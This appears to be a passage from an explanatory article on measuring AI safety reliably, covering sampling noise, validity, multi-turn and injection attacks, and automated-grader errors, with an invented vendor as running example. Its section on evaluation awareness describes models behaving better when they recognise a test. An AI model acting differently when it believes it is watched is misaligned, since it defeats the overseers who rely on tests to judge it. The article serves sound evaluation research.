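Model C's gain would be distinguishable from noise only if the run-to-run standard deviation were below about 5 points. The vendor could estimate that standard deviation without new data by pooling the variation within its ten arms, each of which has three runs. The estimate would be usable if the models are about equally noisy. A single arm isn't enough, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs could easily be off by a factor of several.

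### When one run is enough

Averaging over scenarios reduces run-to-run noise, as averaging over runs does, so a test with many scenarios needs fewer runs. Feng and colleagues tested each model on several hundred to about a thousand pairings of a task with a harness, the software through which the model acts. The average failure rate had a standard deviation of only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points across the four repetitions, so one run would have given nearly the same average.

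A test of medium size can also be fairly stable. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often attacks succeed when malicious instructions are hidden in the files and reusable guides that agents rely on. In three runs of the same 60 cases on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded 25, 25 and 29 times, a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. Results were less steady for parts of the test. In one risk area with ten cases, the attack succeeded 2, 6 and 6 times. A vendor that reports scores by category therefore needs more runs than one that reports only the total.

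Verdicts on single prompts are even less stable. Larsen compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority label among 20 responses to the same prompt. They agreed 92.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three responses and 97.8% with ten, although these samples came from the same 20 responses as the majority label.

A 7.5% error rate on single prompts shifts the overall failure rate by less than 7.5 points, because errors that make the model look safer partly cancel those that make it look worse. The errors matter more to someone using the results to decide which prompts need fixing. They also cluster by subject. By Larsen's measure, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

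*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) argues for far more repetition. The study put 90 prompts to four models, with three samples per prompt in one test and up to 100 in another. With three samples at temperature zero, Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 samples at the same temperature, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%, counting incoherent replies and replies that didn't clearly refuse as failures. Broadwater found that the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt.

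Comparing those scores with the failure rates doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. The three-sample score gave half credit to replies that failed to refuse clearly, while the failure rate counted them as full failures. Gemma's 100-sample results would still score only about 0.88 with half credit for those replies. More samples make an average more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it, so something else probably differed between the two tests.

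### The average failure rate and the chance of at least one failure

The share of prompts that fail at least once does rise with the number of attempts. If prompt $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, the two quantities are

$$\text{average rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{at least one failure in } k \text{ tries} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

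A model that always fails on the same 5% of prompts and a model that has a 5% chance of failing on every prompt would look about the same in a single run. After 20 attempts at each prompt, the first model will still have failed on only 5% of them, but the second will have failed at least once on about 64%. An attacker who can keep trying would therefore much prefer the second model.

Real models fall in between. Across all of Feng and colleagues' combinations of model, harness and task, the agent caused harm in 46.0% of single runs, and 55.0% of combinations had at least one harmful run out of four. If the runs had been independent, each with a 46% chance of harm, the second figure would have been above 91%. Most of the risk therefore came from tasks on which a model failed repeatedly, but other failures were occasional, and a single run would have missed harm in about 9% of combinations.

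Larsen also estimated how many attempts an attacker should expect to make before the first success. The median was two among prompts for which at least one of a model's 20 responses complied with the harmful request.

A vendor should say whether its harm rate is an average over single runs or the share of tasks in which any run caused harm, and how many runs each task had. Feng and colleagues' main results count a task as harmful if any of its four runs caused harm. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, combined over harnesses, that rate is 25.4%, while the average over single runs is 19.1%. If one vendor published the first kind of figure and a competitor published the second, the competitor's model would look safer even if the two behaved identically.

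A scenario that gives the same result in every run may still be unpredictable. Feng and colleagues note that four harmless or four harmful runs don't prove that an agent always behaves that way. An agent with a 10% chance of causing harm in each run completes four runs without harm about 66% of the time. Similarly, three runs without a critical failure on one of model C's scenarios rule out only failure rates above 63% for that scenario.

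### Why temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

Repeated runs are still needed at temperature zero, because the rounding and batching effects described earlier remain. Larsen ran each prompt five times at this setting. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one label, though some of those changes came from the grader.

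Temperature zero makes verdicts steadier. For Llama, a single response matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. But this stability also means that repeated runs add almost no evidence. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, runs each of its 225 items 30 times at temperature zero. Treating the 6,750 answers as independent would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small, so *GYROval* averages the runs for each item before further analysis.

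Customers may also use the model at another temperature, where its failure rate can be different. In Broadwater's test, GPT-OSS-20B failed on about 8% of responses at temperature zero and 3% at 0.8, so a test at zero doesn't necessarily give the lowest or highest failure rate. Some products don't show the temperature, and four of the five harnesses in Feng and colleagues' test left it to the service running the model. A vendor should do its repeated runs at the settings its customers will use.

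### Changes in hosted models

Commercial models run on their providers' servers, and a provider can change the model, its default settings or its filters without changing the name customers use. Three runs on one afternoon would show none of this variation. Gautam and colleagues designed SimpleAudit to be rerun because the model and its safeguards may change after the first test. Broadwater's calculations leave out long-term drift, and the other repeated-run studies discussed here didn't measure it, so its usual size is unclear.

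Drift does the most damage when a vendor tests the two arms on different dates. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of a model's true score from one date to another. The variance of the difference between the arms is then

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{m} + 2\tau^2$$

and more runs reduce only the first term. With 27 runs per arm and a run-to-run standard deviation of 10.4, the standard error is 2.8 points if nothing changes between the dates. If $\tau$ were just 3 points, a purely hypothetical figure, it would be 5.1, and the vendor could no longer distinguish a gain of 8 points from zero.

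Even a careful stability check can fail to separate model drift from chance. Jin and colleagues took the first of their three runs from their original evaluation and did the other two separately. The risk area that went from 2 successful attacks in the first run to 6 in each of the others may have changed by chance, which is quite possible with ten cases, or because the hosted model had changed.

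Alternating the arms largely removes the problem from the comparison. The vendor runs each scenario with and without the layer in quick succession, so any change affects both arms about equally. Feng and colleagues scheduled their test similarly, starting the first repetition of every combination before the second repetition of any. But if the provider updates model C a month later, the vendor's figures are for a model that customers can no longer use, and the layer may help the new version more, less or not at all. The vendor should publish the test dates and the exact model version, where the provider offers a fixed one, and rerun both arms after an update.

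## Whether the test questions and conditions measure safety

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named for, and a test can lack it at any sample size. More scenarios, more runs and careful scheduling bring a score closer to the value the same test would give if repeated indefinitely, but that value may have little to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd definition that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A tester could measure the rate of such responses very precisely and learn nothing about safety.

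In most real tests the mismatch is partial. Suppose the invented vendor's eight scenarios flatter its safety layer, so that the gain they would show after unlimited runs is $b$ points larger than the gain customers would get. With a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sigma$ and $m$ runs per arm, the expected squared error of the vendor's estimate is

$$b^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{m}$$

and extra runs shrink only the second term. Take $b = 5$ and $\sigma = 10.4$, the higher of the noise figures considered earlier. With three runs per arm, the 95% interval is about 17 points wide on each side and contains the customers' true gain 91% of the time. With 300 runs per arm it is less than 2 points wide on each side and almost never contains it. The bigger test has a smaller error on average, but its interval is far more misleading, because it covers only the error that comes from chance.

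### How often testers check

Even peer-reviewed work often lacks evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 conference articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined the property they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example of a property without an agreed definition. The articles date from 2018 to 2024 and mostly concern capabilities, so the percentages don't apply directly to vendors' safety reports. However, those reports usually aren't peer reviewed, so they are unlikely to do better.

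One way to check validity, taken from psychology, is to compare tests with each other. Two tests of the same property should rank models similarly, and tests of different properties should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 53 models and 48 of 56 benchmarks, after dropping those that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings. Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed with one another, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Among tests labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations that were near zero or negative.

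Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these safety benchmarks are badly made. Safety may have several dimensions that don't necessarily improve together, and what counts as safe can depend on the user and the task. Either way, a good result on one refusal test gives a buyer only weak evidence of a good result on another.

Some safety scores also reflect general capability. In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent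 commercial model releases.

When a lab reports a higher BBQ score for its new model, the gain may therefore come from better reasoning rather than less bias. This is less of a problem for a vendor testing a safety layer, because the vendor compares the same model with and without the layer. But a layer that told the model to reread the question before answering could also raise the score by improving reasoning. The correlations don't show how much of a BBQ score reflects reasoning, because Desai and colleagues did not separate out the general ability that may raise scores on many tests.

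### Two conditions for comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together justify comparing two attack success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the quantities the two rates are meant to measure. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate validly measures its own quantity.

The first condition often fails because testers count successes differently. In one published comparison of two attack methods on the same model, the rates were 89% and 31%. For the first method, the testers drew 392 responses for each harmful goal and judged the most promising one. For the second they judged a single response. If a goal has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

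$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} = 1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

Even a goal with a 0.1% chance of success per try would be achieved at least once about 32% of the time. The first method may be better, but the two percentages don't establish that.

Repeating the same prompts can be enough to produce a high success rate. One study reported a 31% success rate for the small open model Llama 2 7B with one response per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain prompts from that study, allowed 50 responses to each at a temperature that made the replies more varied, and found a rate of 83%. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough.

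A vendor could make the same mistake when comparing runs with and without its safety layer. If the layer did nothing and each scenario had a 10% chance of failing per run, counting the worst of three runs without the layer but the average run with it would make the failure rate appear to fall from 27% to 10%. The invented vendor treats both sets of runs alike, so its comparison within each model meets the first condition.

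The second condition depends partly on the prompts. Many of the 160 prompts, which were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, did not do so on any reasonable reading. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The original study had treated answers to prompts in this category as policy violations and reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

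With prompts like these, a layer that made a model refuse to discuss dating apps would lower the attack success rate, and its vendor could present the extra refusals as a safety gain. To prevent this, someone who knows the subject can write down, before the test is run, what a full answer to each scenario would contain and whether it would harm anyone. This takes little work for eight scenarios. The results can still be wrong if the grader fails to recognise that harm in the replies.

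A safety result also depends on which harms the test covers, even when every prompt is fair. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) ran the same attacks on two successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash. The overall success rate rose only from 58% to 62%, but successes fell from 10 in 12 to 4 in 12 for self-harm content and rose from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6 for cyberbullying. These counts are small, but testing only self-harm would have made the newer version look much safer, while testing only cyberbullying would have made it look much less safe.

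### Refusal as a stand-in for safety

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. By that standard a refusal can be the wrong response, although many tests count refusals as safe. The post gives suicide and self-harm as an example: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

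Crediting the model for directing the user to help doesn't solve the problem. In the audit by Steel and colleagues, a language model posed as a determined user and tried to get harmful content from chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a crisis line or similar resource in 49 of the 84 conversations about self-harm, but in three of those 49 they also supplied the harmful content. They supplied it in 37% of the conversations without a referral, so a referral does go along with caution. But a sub-score that only checked for a referral would have passed all three failures.

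An answer's safety can also depend on who receives it. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to ordinary questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model rated the answers twice on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a specific person whose profile a professional had written. The answers averaged about 5 ("safe") without the profile, but the same answers averaged about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people.

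Putting more of the person's circumstances into the prompt did not fully close the gap. The study was exploratory, and Kempermann and colleagues did not formally check the grader against human ratings, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The invented vendor's eight scenarios would have the same limitation if the grader saw only the prompt and the reply.

### Question format and the software around the model

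The same question can test different things in different formats. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format was about twice as strong a predictor of agreement between two benchmarks as a shared concept. Multiple-choice refusal tests, for example, can agree more closely with other multiple-choice tests than with refusal tests that use written answers.

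Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured such effects. Gringras pre-registered the main experiment, publishing the plan before collecting data. The experiment comprised 60,112 scored evaluations of six leading models on four benchmarks, which covered bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, programs that wrap a model and manage its work.

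The format results come from a smaller, separate experiment with 4,400 evaluations of five models. Gringras fixed its design in advance but did not pre-register it. Switching the same items from multiple choice to written answers raised the measured safety score by 4.8 percentage points on bias and 19.6 on sycophancy. The switch lowered the score on a general-knowledge test, included for comparison, by 9.2 points.

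The reported gap of about 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and written answers overstates the effect of format alone on the models, because the grader changed too. A program extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the written ones. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to the measurement, not to a change in the model's underlying safety. A vendor that tested one arm by multiple choice and the other in free text would get a similar difference even if the layer being tested had no effect.

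Two of the three scaffolds each lowered the pooled score by only 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, divides a task among several copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or roughly one extra failure for every 14 questions. The pooled figure averages over large changes in opposite directions for different models.

The map-reduce result is less alarming given how it arose. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies of the model wrote free-text answers. A final step that did see the options then had to convert those answers into a choice. Some or all of the 7.3 points may come from the missing options rather than from a greater willingness to do harm. A user would still get the worse answer, but the fix would be to change the scaffold software.

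A safety layer that rewrites the user's prompt or tells the model how to structure its reply can also move the score by changing the question. The hypothetical vendor could check for this by adding a third test condition that replaces the layer with a neutral prompt of similar length and layout. Any gain that also appeared with the neutral prompt would not come from the layer's safety content.

### The model and the product people use

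Vendors usually test models through the API, the interface other software uses to send prompts to a model. Most people use an app, which can add hidden instructions, filters and age checks. As described earlier, Anthropic's instructions for claude.ai raised one model's share of harmless responses by nearly five percentage points. Steel and colleagues ran 60 simulated conversations on each of seven systems, covering six kinds of harm named in a Canadian online-safety bill.

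| Chatbot | Attack success rate through the API | Attack success rate in the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | no public API | 5% |

For the ChatGPT row, Steel and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, but they found that the app mostly used the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5. The app's 24-point advantage could therefore come from its safeguards, the different models or both. The Gemini and Claude differences are three conversations each, well within what chance could produce.

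Meta AI's 5% is hard to interpret because its filter blocked 87% of the conversations, mostly at the harmless opening message, before the requests became harmful. Steel and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, arguing that vendors who over-refuse already lose frustrated users to competitors. Without that measurement, the audit can't show how much of Meta AI's low rate comes from detecting danger and how much from blocking harmless messages on sensitive subjects.

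Testing through the API is reasonable for the invented vendor if its customers also build on the API. But those customers will add their own instructions, tools and filters. In an app that already blocks most harmful requests, a layer has few failures left to prevent, so a 16-point gain on the bare model could shrink to almost nothing.

### Single prompts and conversations

People usually send a model more than one message, and Ryan quotes Anthropic's warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user, as in SimpleAudit. The tested model fails the whole conversation if any of its responses is inappropriate.

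Single-prompt tests can make a model look much safer than tests that run over several turns. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* describes a test in which researchers at the Swiss university EPFL gave AI agents 176 harmful tasks. Some models completed harmful tasks at about twice the rate over several turns as in single-prompt tests.

The any-point rule also changes what the failure rate measures. Each extra reply gives a model another chance to fail, as repeated attempts at one prompt do. The rates in the Canadian audit reflect the most harmful reply in up to 20 turns, so they are not comparable with the results of a one-prompt test.

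Conversation length can also differ between the arms. If a safety layer makes the model end a conversation at the first suspicious message, the model has fewer chances to fail and its score improves. Users may be no safer if they can simply open a new chat, which most tests don't simulate. Attack success rates that are low on a fixed set of prompts may also rise when attackers adapt to the model's replies.

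### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that a scenario is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would with a real user. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026), an update to a tool that audits models in simulated conversations, added measures to make its scenarios more realistic for this reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

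If a model recognises a share $q$ of the scenarios as tests, its measured failure rate is

$$q\,p_{\text{test}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{use}}$$

where $p_{\text{test}}$ is its failure rate when it recognises a test and $p_{\text{use}}$ its rate when it doesn't. To take hypothetical numbers, let the rates be 1% and 10%. A model that recognises 60% of the scenarios has a measured rate of 4.6%, less than half its rate in real use.

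Comparing two arms removes this error only if the model recognises the test equally often in both. A layer full of warnings about manipulation and dangerous requests might make the scenarios look more like a test. If it raised the recognised share from 60% to 90%, the measured rate would fall from 4.6% to 1.9% even if the model treated people it believes to be real exactly as before. The same warnings might also make the model more careful outside a test, and readers can't distinguish the two effects from the score alone.

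According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that a model can score well because the test questions were in its training data, and recommends new and varied questions. The developers of a safety layer can overfit without training a model, by adjusting their prompt until it passes all eight scenarios. They could guard against this by finalizing the prompt before someone else writes the scenarios.

### What a narrow test can support

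Narrow tests can still be useful despite these problems. Batalis, a biochemist, compares safety evaluations with laboratory experiments. An experiment showing that a drug slows the growth of two lines of lung cancer cells can be sound even though it doesn't show what the drug would do in a patient. Similarly, a test showing that a model can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols is useful, although it isn't direct evidence that the model could help someone rescue a failed experiment.

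For some purposes, a narrow set of test questions is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their two conditions to testing that aims only to find examples of bad behaviour. A company whose chatbot answers questions about tax forms may also care more about 50 realistic tax conversations than about a broad safety score.

The invented vendor could defend a claim about its eight scenarios if the gains held up over more runs. It would have to name the scenarios' subjects, how it accessed the models and which grader it used, and replace "safety gains" with something like "higher scores on our test". To keep the word "safety", it would need evidence connecting the scores to what happens in use. For example, it could take a random sample of customers' real conversations, have people review them without knowing which ones used the layer, and see whether the models that gained most on the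 test also improved most in those conversations. Similar checks are uncommon even in research, as only 31.2% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

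## Errors made by the automated grader

A test with realistic scenarios still gives a wrong result if the grader misjudges the replies. In most vendor tests the grader is a language model. For each reply, the testing software builds a prompt from the scenario, the reply and a rubric (written criteria for each verdict), and the grader returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". A program then extracts and counts the labels. The grader can misread a reply, apply the rubric more strictly than a person would, or react to wording unrelated to harm.

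Two rates describe the grader's errors, with careful human judgement as the truth. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags as harmful. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags as harmful. Many papers call the TPR sensitivity and report specificity, which is 1 − FPR, instead of the FPR.

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's responses is harmful. The grader flags a fraction TPR of those, plus a fraction FPR of the remaining $1-p$, so the observed failure rate is

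$$q = \text{TPR}\times p + \text{FPR}\times(1-p)$$

A model that never fails would still have an observed failure rate equal to the FPR, however many responses the vendor collects.

When the grader's error rates are the same in both arms, the observed difference between the arms is, on average, the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. Equal errors therefore tend to shrink a real gain, and on average they don't create a gain where there is none. For example, a grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 would turn a real improvement of 10 points into 8.

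### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

If a grader makes different errors on two systems, one can appear safer than the other even when both fail equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail on half of all attacks. The grader is 80% accurate on both, yet the average observed failure rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The grader misses more failures on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, which can't be seen from overall accuracy.

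The same thing can happen between the two arms of a safety-layer test. In this invented example, the layer makes replies sound more cautious but doesn't make them any less harmful.

| | True failure rate | TPR | FPR | Observed failure rate | Grader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the layer | 20% | 0.9 | 0.10 | 26% | 90% |
| With the layer | 20% | 0.7 | 0.05 | 18% | 90% |

The vendor could announce that its layer cut failures by nearly a third and truthfully add that the grader was 90% accurate in both arms.

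Real graders make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based grader and one built on GPT-4 often marked a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake that was rare with other models. They recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each model and attack method, which jailbreak studies rarely do.

Cautious wording doesn't always improve a model's safety score. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, checked 400 of GPT-4o's labels and found 33 harmful responses labelled safe and 15 harmless ones labelled unsafe. The errors on harmless responses usually came from strong cautionary language or misread context. A layer that adds warnings could therefore raise the observed failure rate with one grader and lower it with another.

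*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safety add-on for models that process audio, compared its grader with people on 500 responses. The grader flagged 183 of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe (a TPR of 98%), but also 43 of the 314 they considered safe (an FPR of 14%). *SARSteer* concludes that its reported improvement is, if anything, too small. This would follow if the rates were the same with and without the add-on, but the published counts combine the two conditions, so they can't show whether that is true. The grader's false alarms came from words about the topic, so an add-on that produced shorter refusals could reduce the false alarms and make the improvement look too large.

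### How much depends on the choice of grader

Gringras shows how far conclusions can change with the grader. An early version of the study used a keyword classifier, which recognises refusals by typical phrases, although the pre-registered plan specified a language model. The two methods agreed poorly over 11,622 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, one measure of information leaking between a scaffold's steps was 39.3% with the keyword classifier and 4.4% with the language model. Changing the grader also turned a 14.2-point drop in one DeepSeek measure into a 3.6-point rise.

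Keyword classifiers tend to misclassify long-winded reasoning as partial compliance, so they are a poor choice when one arm produces longer replies. However, the comparison doesn't prove that the language model's verdicts were correct. A second language model gave the same verdict in 94.7% of 3,451 cases, but both models could have made the same mistakes.

Small graders can miss many serious failures. Gautam and colleagues compared graders of several sizes with a GPT-5 reference when they validated SimpleAudit. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the conversations that the reference rated as severe failures. The two largest local graders did so about 10% of the time, and the reference disagreed with itself in this way 4% of the time. Because the reference was a stronger model, these rates don't show how often the graders would disagree with people.

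Misses on that scale would undermine the invented report's claim that model C had no critical failures. If the vendor's grader caught only 56% of critical failures, the upper bound on model C's true failure rate would rise from 11.7% to 21%, assuming the 24 responses were independent. Allowing for repeated runs of the same scenarios would raise the bound to about 39%.

Gautam and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores came from each model. They used partial eta-squared, which is the share of variance that one factor explains after removing what the other factors explain, so the shares needn't add up to 1. It was 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor (the model playing the user) and 0.25 for the grader. They argue that most of the grader's contribution is a general tendency to be strict or lenient, which cancels when the same grader scores both sides of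 a comparison. That is a good reason to report differences, but doing so wouldn't help in the invented example above, where the grader's errors change with the wording of the reply.

Graders also differ in which mistakes they make. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, one grader, the model Fanar, was tested with a prompt under which it missed violations about 14 times as often as it wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Adding worked examples reduced the ratio to about five. Another grader wrongly flagged acceptable responses more often than it missed violations. One grader's safety filter often blocked it from judging violating responses, and a vendor that dropped such cases would make its model look safer.

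Automated graders sometimes disagree because they apply different standards for what counts as unsafe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that Anthropic's Haiku marked most responses in one category as unsafe, while other graders were more permissive. Haiku's stated reason was that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. If the rubric doesn't specify whether such advice is unsafe, the vendor's choice of grader determines how it is scored.

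*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models grade one another on MT-Bench, a set of 80 general conversation questions. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, depending on the grader. Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest model, gave itself 8.02 out of 10, tying with Gemini for first place, while all four other graders ranked it last.

With a single grader picked at random from such a panel, the variance of a model's average score is

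$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2}{Nm} + \sigma_g^2$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ are the variances between scenarios and between runs, as before, $\sigma_e^2$ is the leftover noise in single verdicts, and $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance between graders' average scores. The last term doesn't shrink with more scenarios or runs. For GPT-5.2's answers to the 80 questions, it was about 0.34, and everything else added up to 0.016.

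Rankings were more consistent on a second test, which covered mental-health support and included safety in its rubric. Four of the five graders produced the same order. The graders' absolute scores still differed widely, with Qwen's average ranging from 1.69 to 3.38 on a five-point scale.

Reported error bars usually leave out the variation that comes from the choice of grader and prompt. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that, in safety and political-ideology tasks, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that included this variation. Confidence intervals that include it would therefore be about two to three times as wide.

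The safety data were 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. Differences between three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Most responses were plainly safe, so the graders disagreed mainly on a few borderline cases. Messing's wider intervals allow for switching to a new grader, so they are too wide for a claim about one fixed panel. They also apply to average scores, not to differences between arms, where some of the grader's effect cancels.

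### Graders that favour their own model family

A grader may give inflated scores to its own replies or to those of models from the same company. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's replies may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for the quality of the replies and still found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own replies too high. GPT and Claude graders also scored replies from other models in their own families too high. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias toward their own replies, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low.

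Later results suggest that a grader's bias toward its own model family is often small and can be positive or negative. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often a grader preferred its own family's output with how often other graders preferred that same output. The difference was +3.8% for Gemma, +2.6% for Llama and −2.8% for Qwen. The task was feedback on stories, so the figures may not apply to safety evaluations.

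Part of the bias may come from telling the grader which model wrote the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated sets of story constraints, which carry no writing style. Graders that weren't told the source showed no preference for their own selections. Labelling a selection as the grader's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Vendors should therefore hide the names of the model and the arm from the grader, which takes almost no effort. The grader might still recognise a model by the style of its reply.

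Self-preference, a grader's bias toward writing from its own model family, is a bigger problem for rankings between models than for tests of a safety layer, because the replies with and without the layer usually come from the same model. An exception is a layer that uses a second model to rewrite replies. If that model belongs to the grader's family, the bias would raise scores only for the replies with the layer.

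### Checking the grader against people

Vendors can detect these errors by having people label some of the same responses. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) sets out a procedure they could follow.

1. Finish the grader's prompt and rubric using separate examples. If the vendor adjusts the grader to fit the labelled responses, it will underestimate the errors on all the others.
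2. Draw a random sample from every model and arm. If both arms answer the same scenarios, label the same scenarios in both.
3. Have people label the sample without knowing the model, the arm or the grader's verdict.
4. Compare the labels with the grader's verdicts in each arm, correct the results, and publish the counts.

Blinding is easy to get wrong. *SARSteer* hid all three pieces of information from its annotators, but *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems, showed its annotators the grader's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this biases their labels towards the verdict. A stock phrase in a reply may also reveal the presence of a safety layer. The vendor could remove such phrases before labelling, as Gringras did with traces of the scaffolds, as long as this doesn't change how harmful the reply is.

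Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and sets 15 as the minimum. Thirty labels can be enough to correct an average but not to measure the grader's TPR. At a 20% failure rate, 30 responses contain about six harmful ones. If the grader caught five of them, the 95% interval for its TPR would be 36% to 99.6%.

The invented vendor has only 24 responses per arm, fewer than the recommended sample. It should have people grade all 240 responses, because automated grading saves much money only in larger tests. At five minutes per response, human grading would take 20 hours, or 40 if two people grade each one.

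### Correcting the estimate

If the error rates are known, the vendor can solve the first formula for the true failure rate:

$$p = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This correction dates from 1978 and is named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. In the invented example, the correction gives (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80 = 20% without the layer and (0.18 − 0.05)/0.65 = 20% with it, which removes the false gain.

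The vendor must use separate error rates for each arm. If it pooled the labels from both arms, it would get a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.075, and the corrected gain would be 11 points instead of 8, which is a larger error than with no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of human labels across models assumes that the grader behaves the same on all of them. Researchers sometimes make that assumption without testing it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct results for 65,704 pairs. Some of the 65,704 pairs compared two human reviewers, but none of the labelled pairs did.

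The correction also becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close together or when there are few labels. In the audit of recommendation systems, one dataset had an error rate estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero.

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the grader to make them more precise:

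$$\hat{p} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_{\text{all}} - \bar{g}_{\text{labelled}})$$

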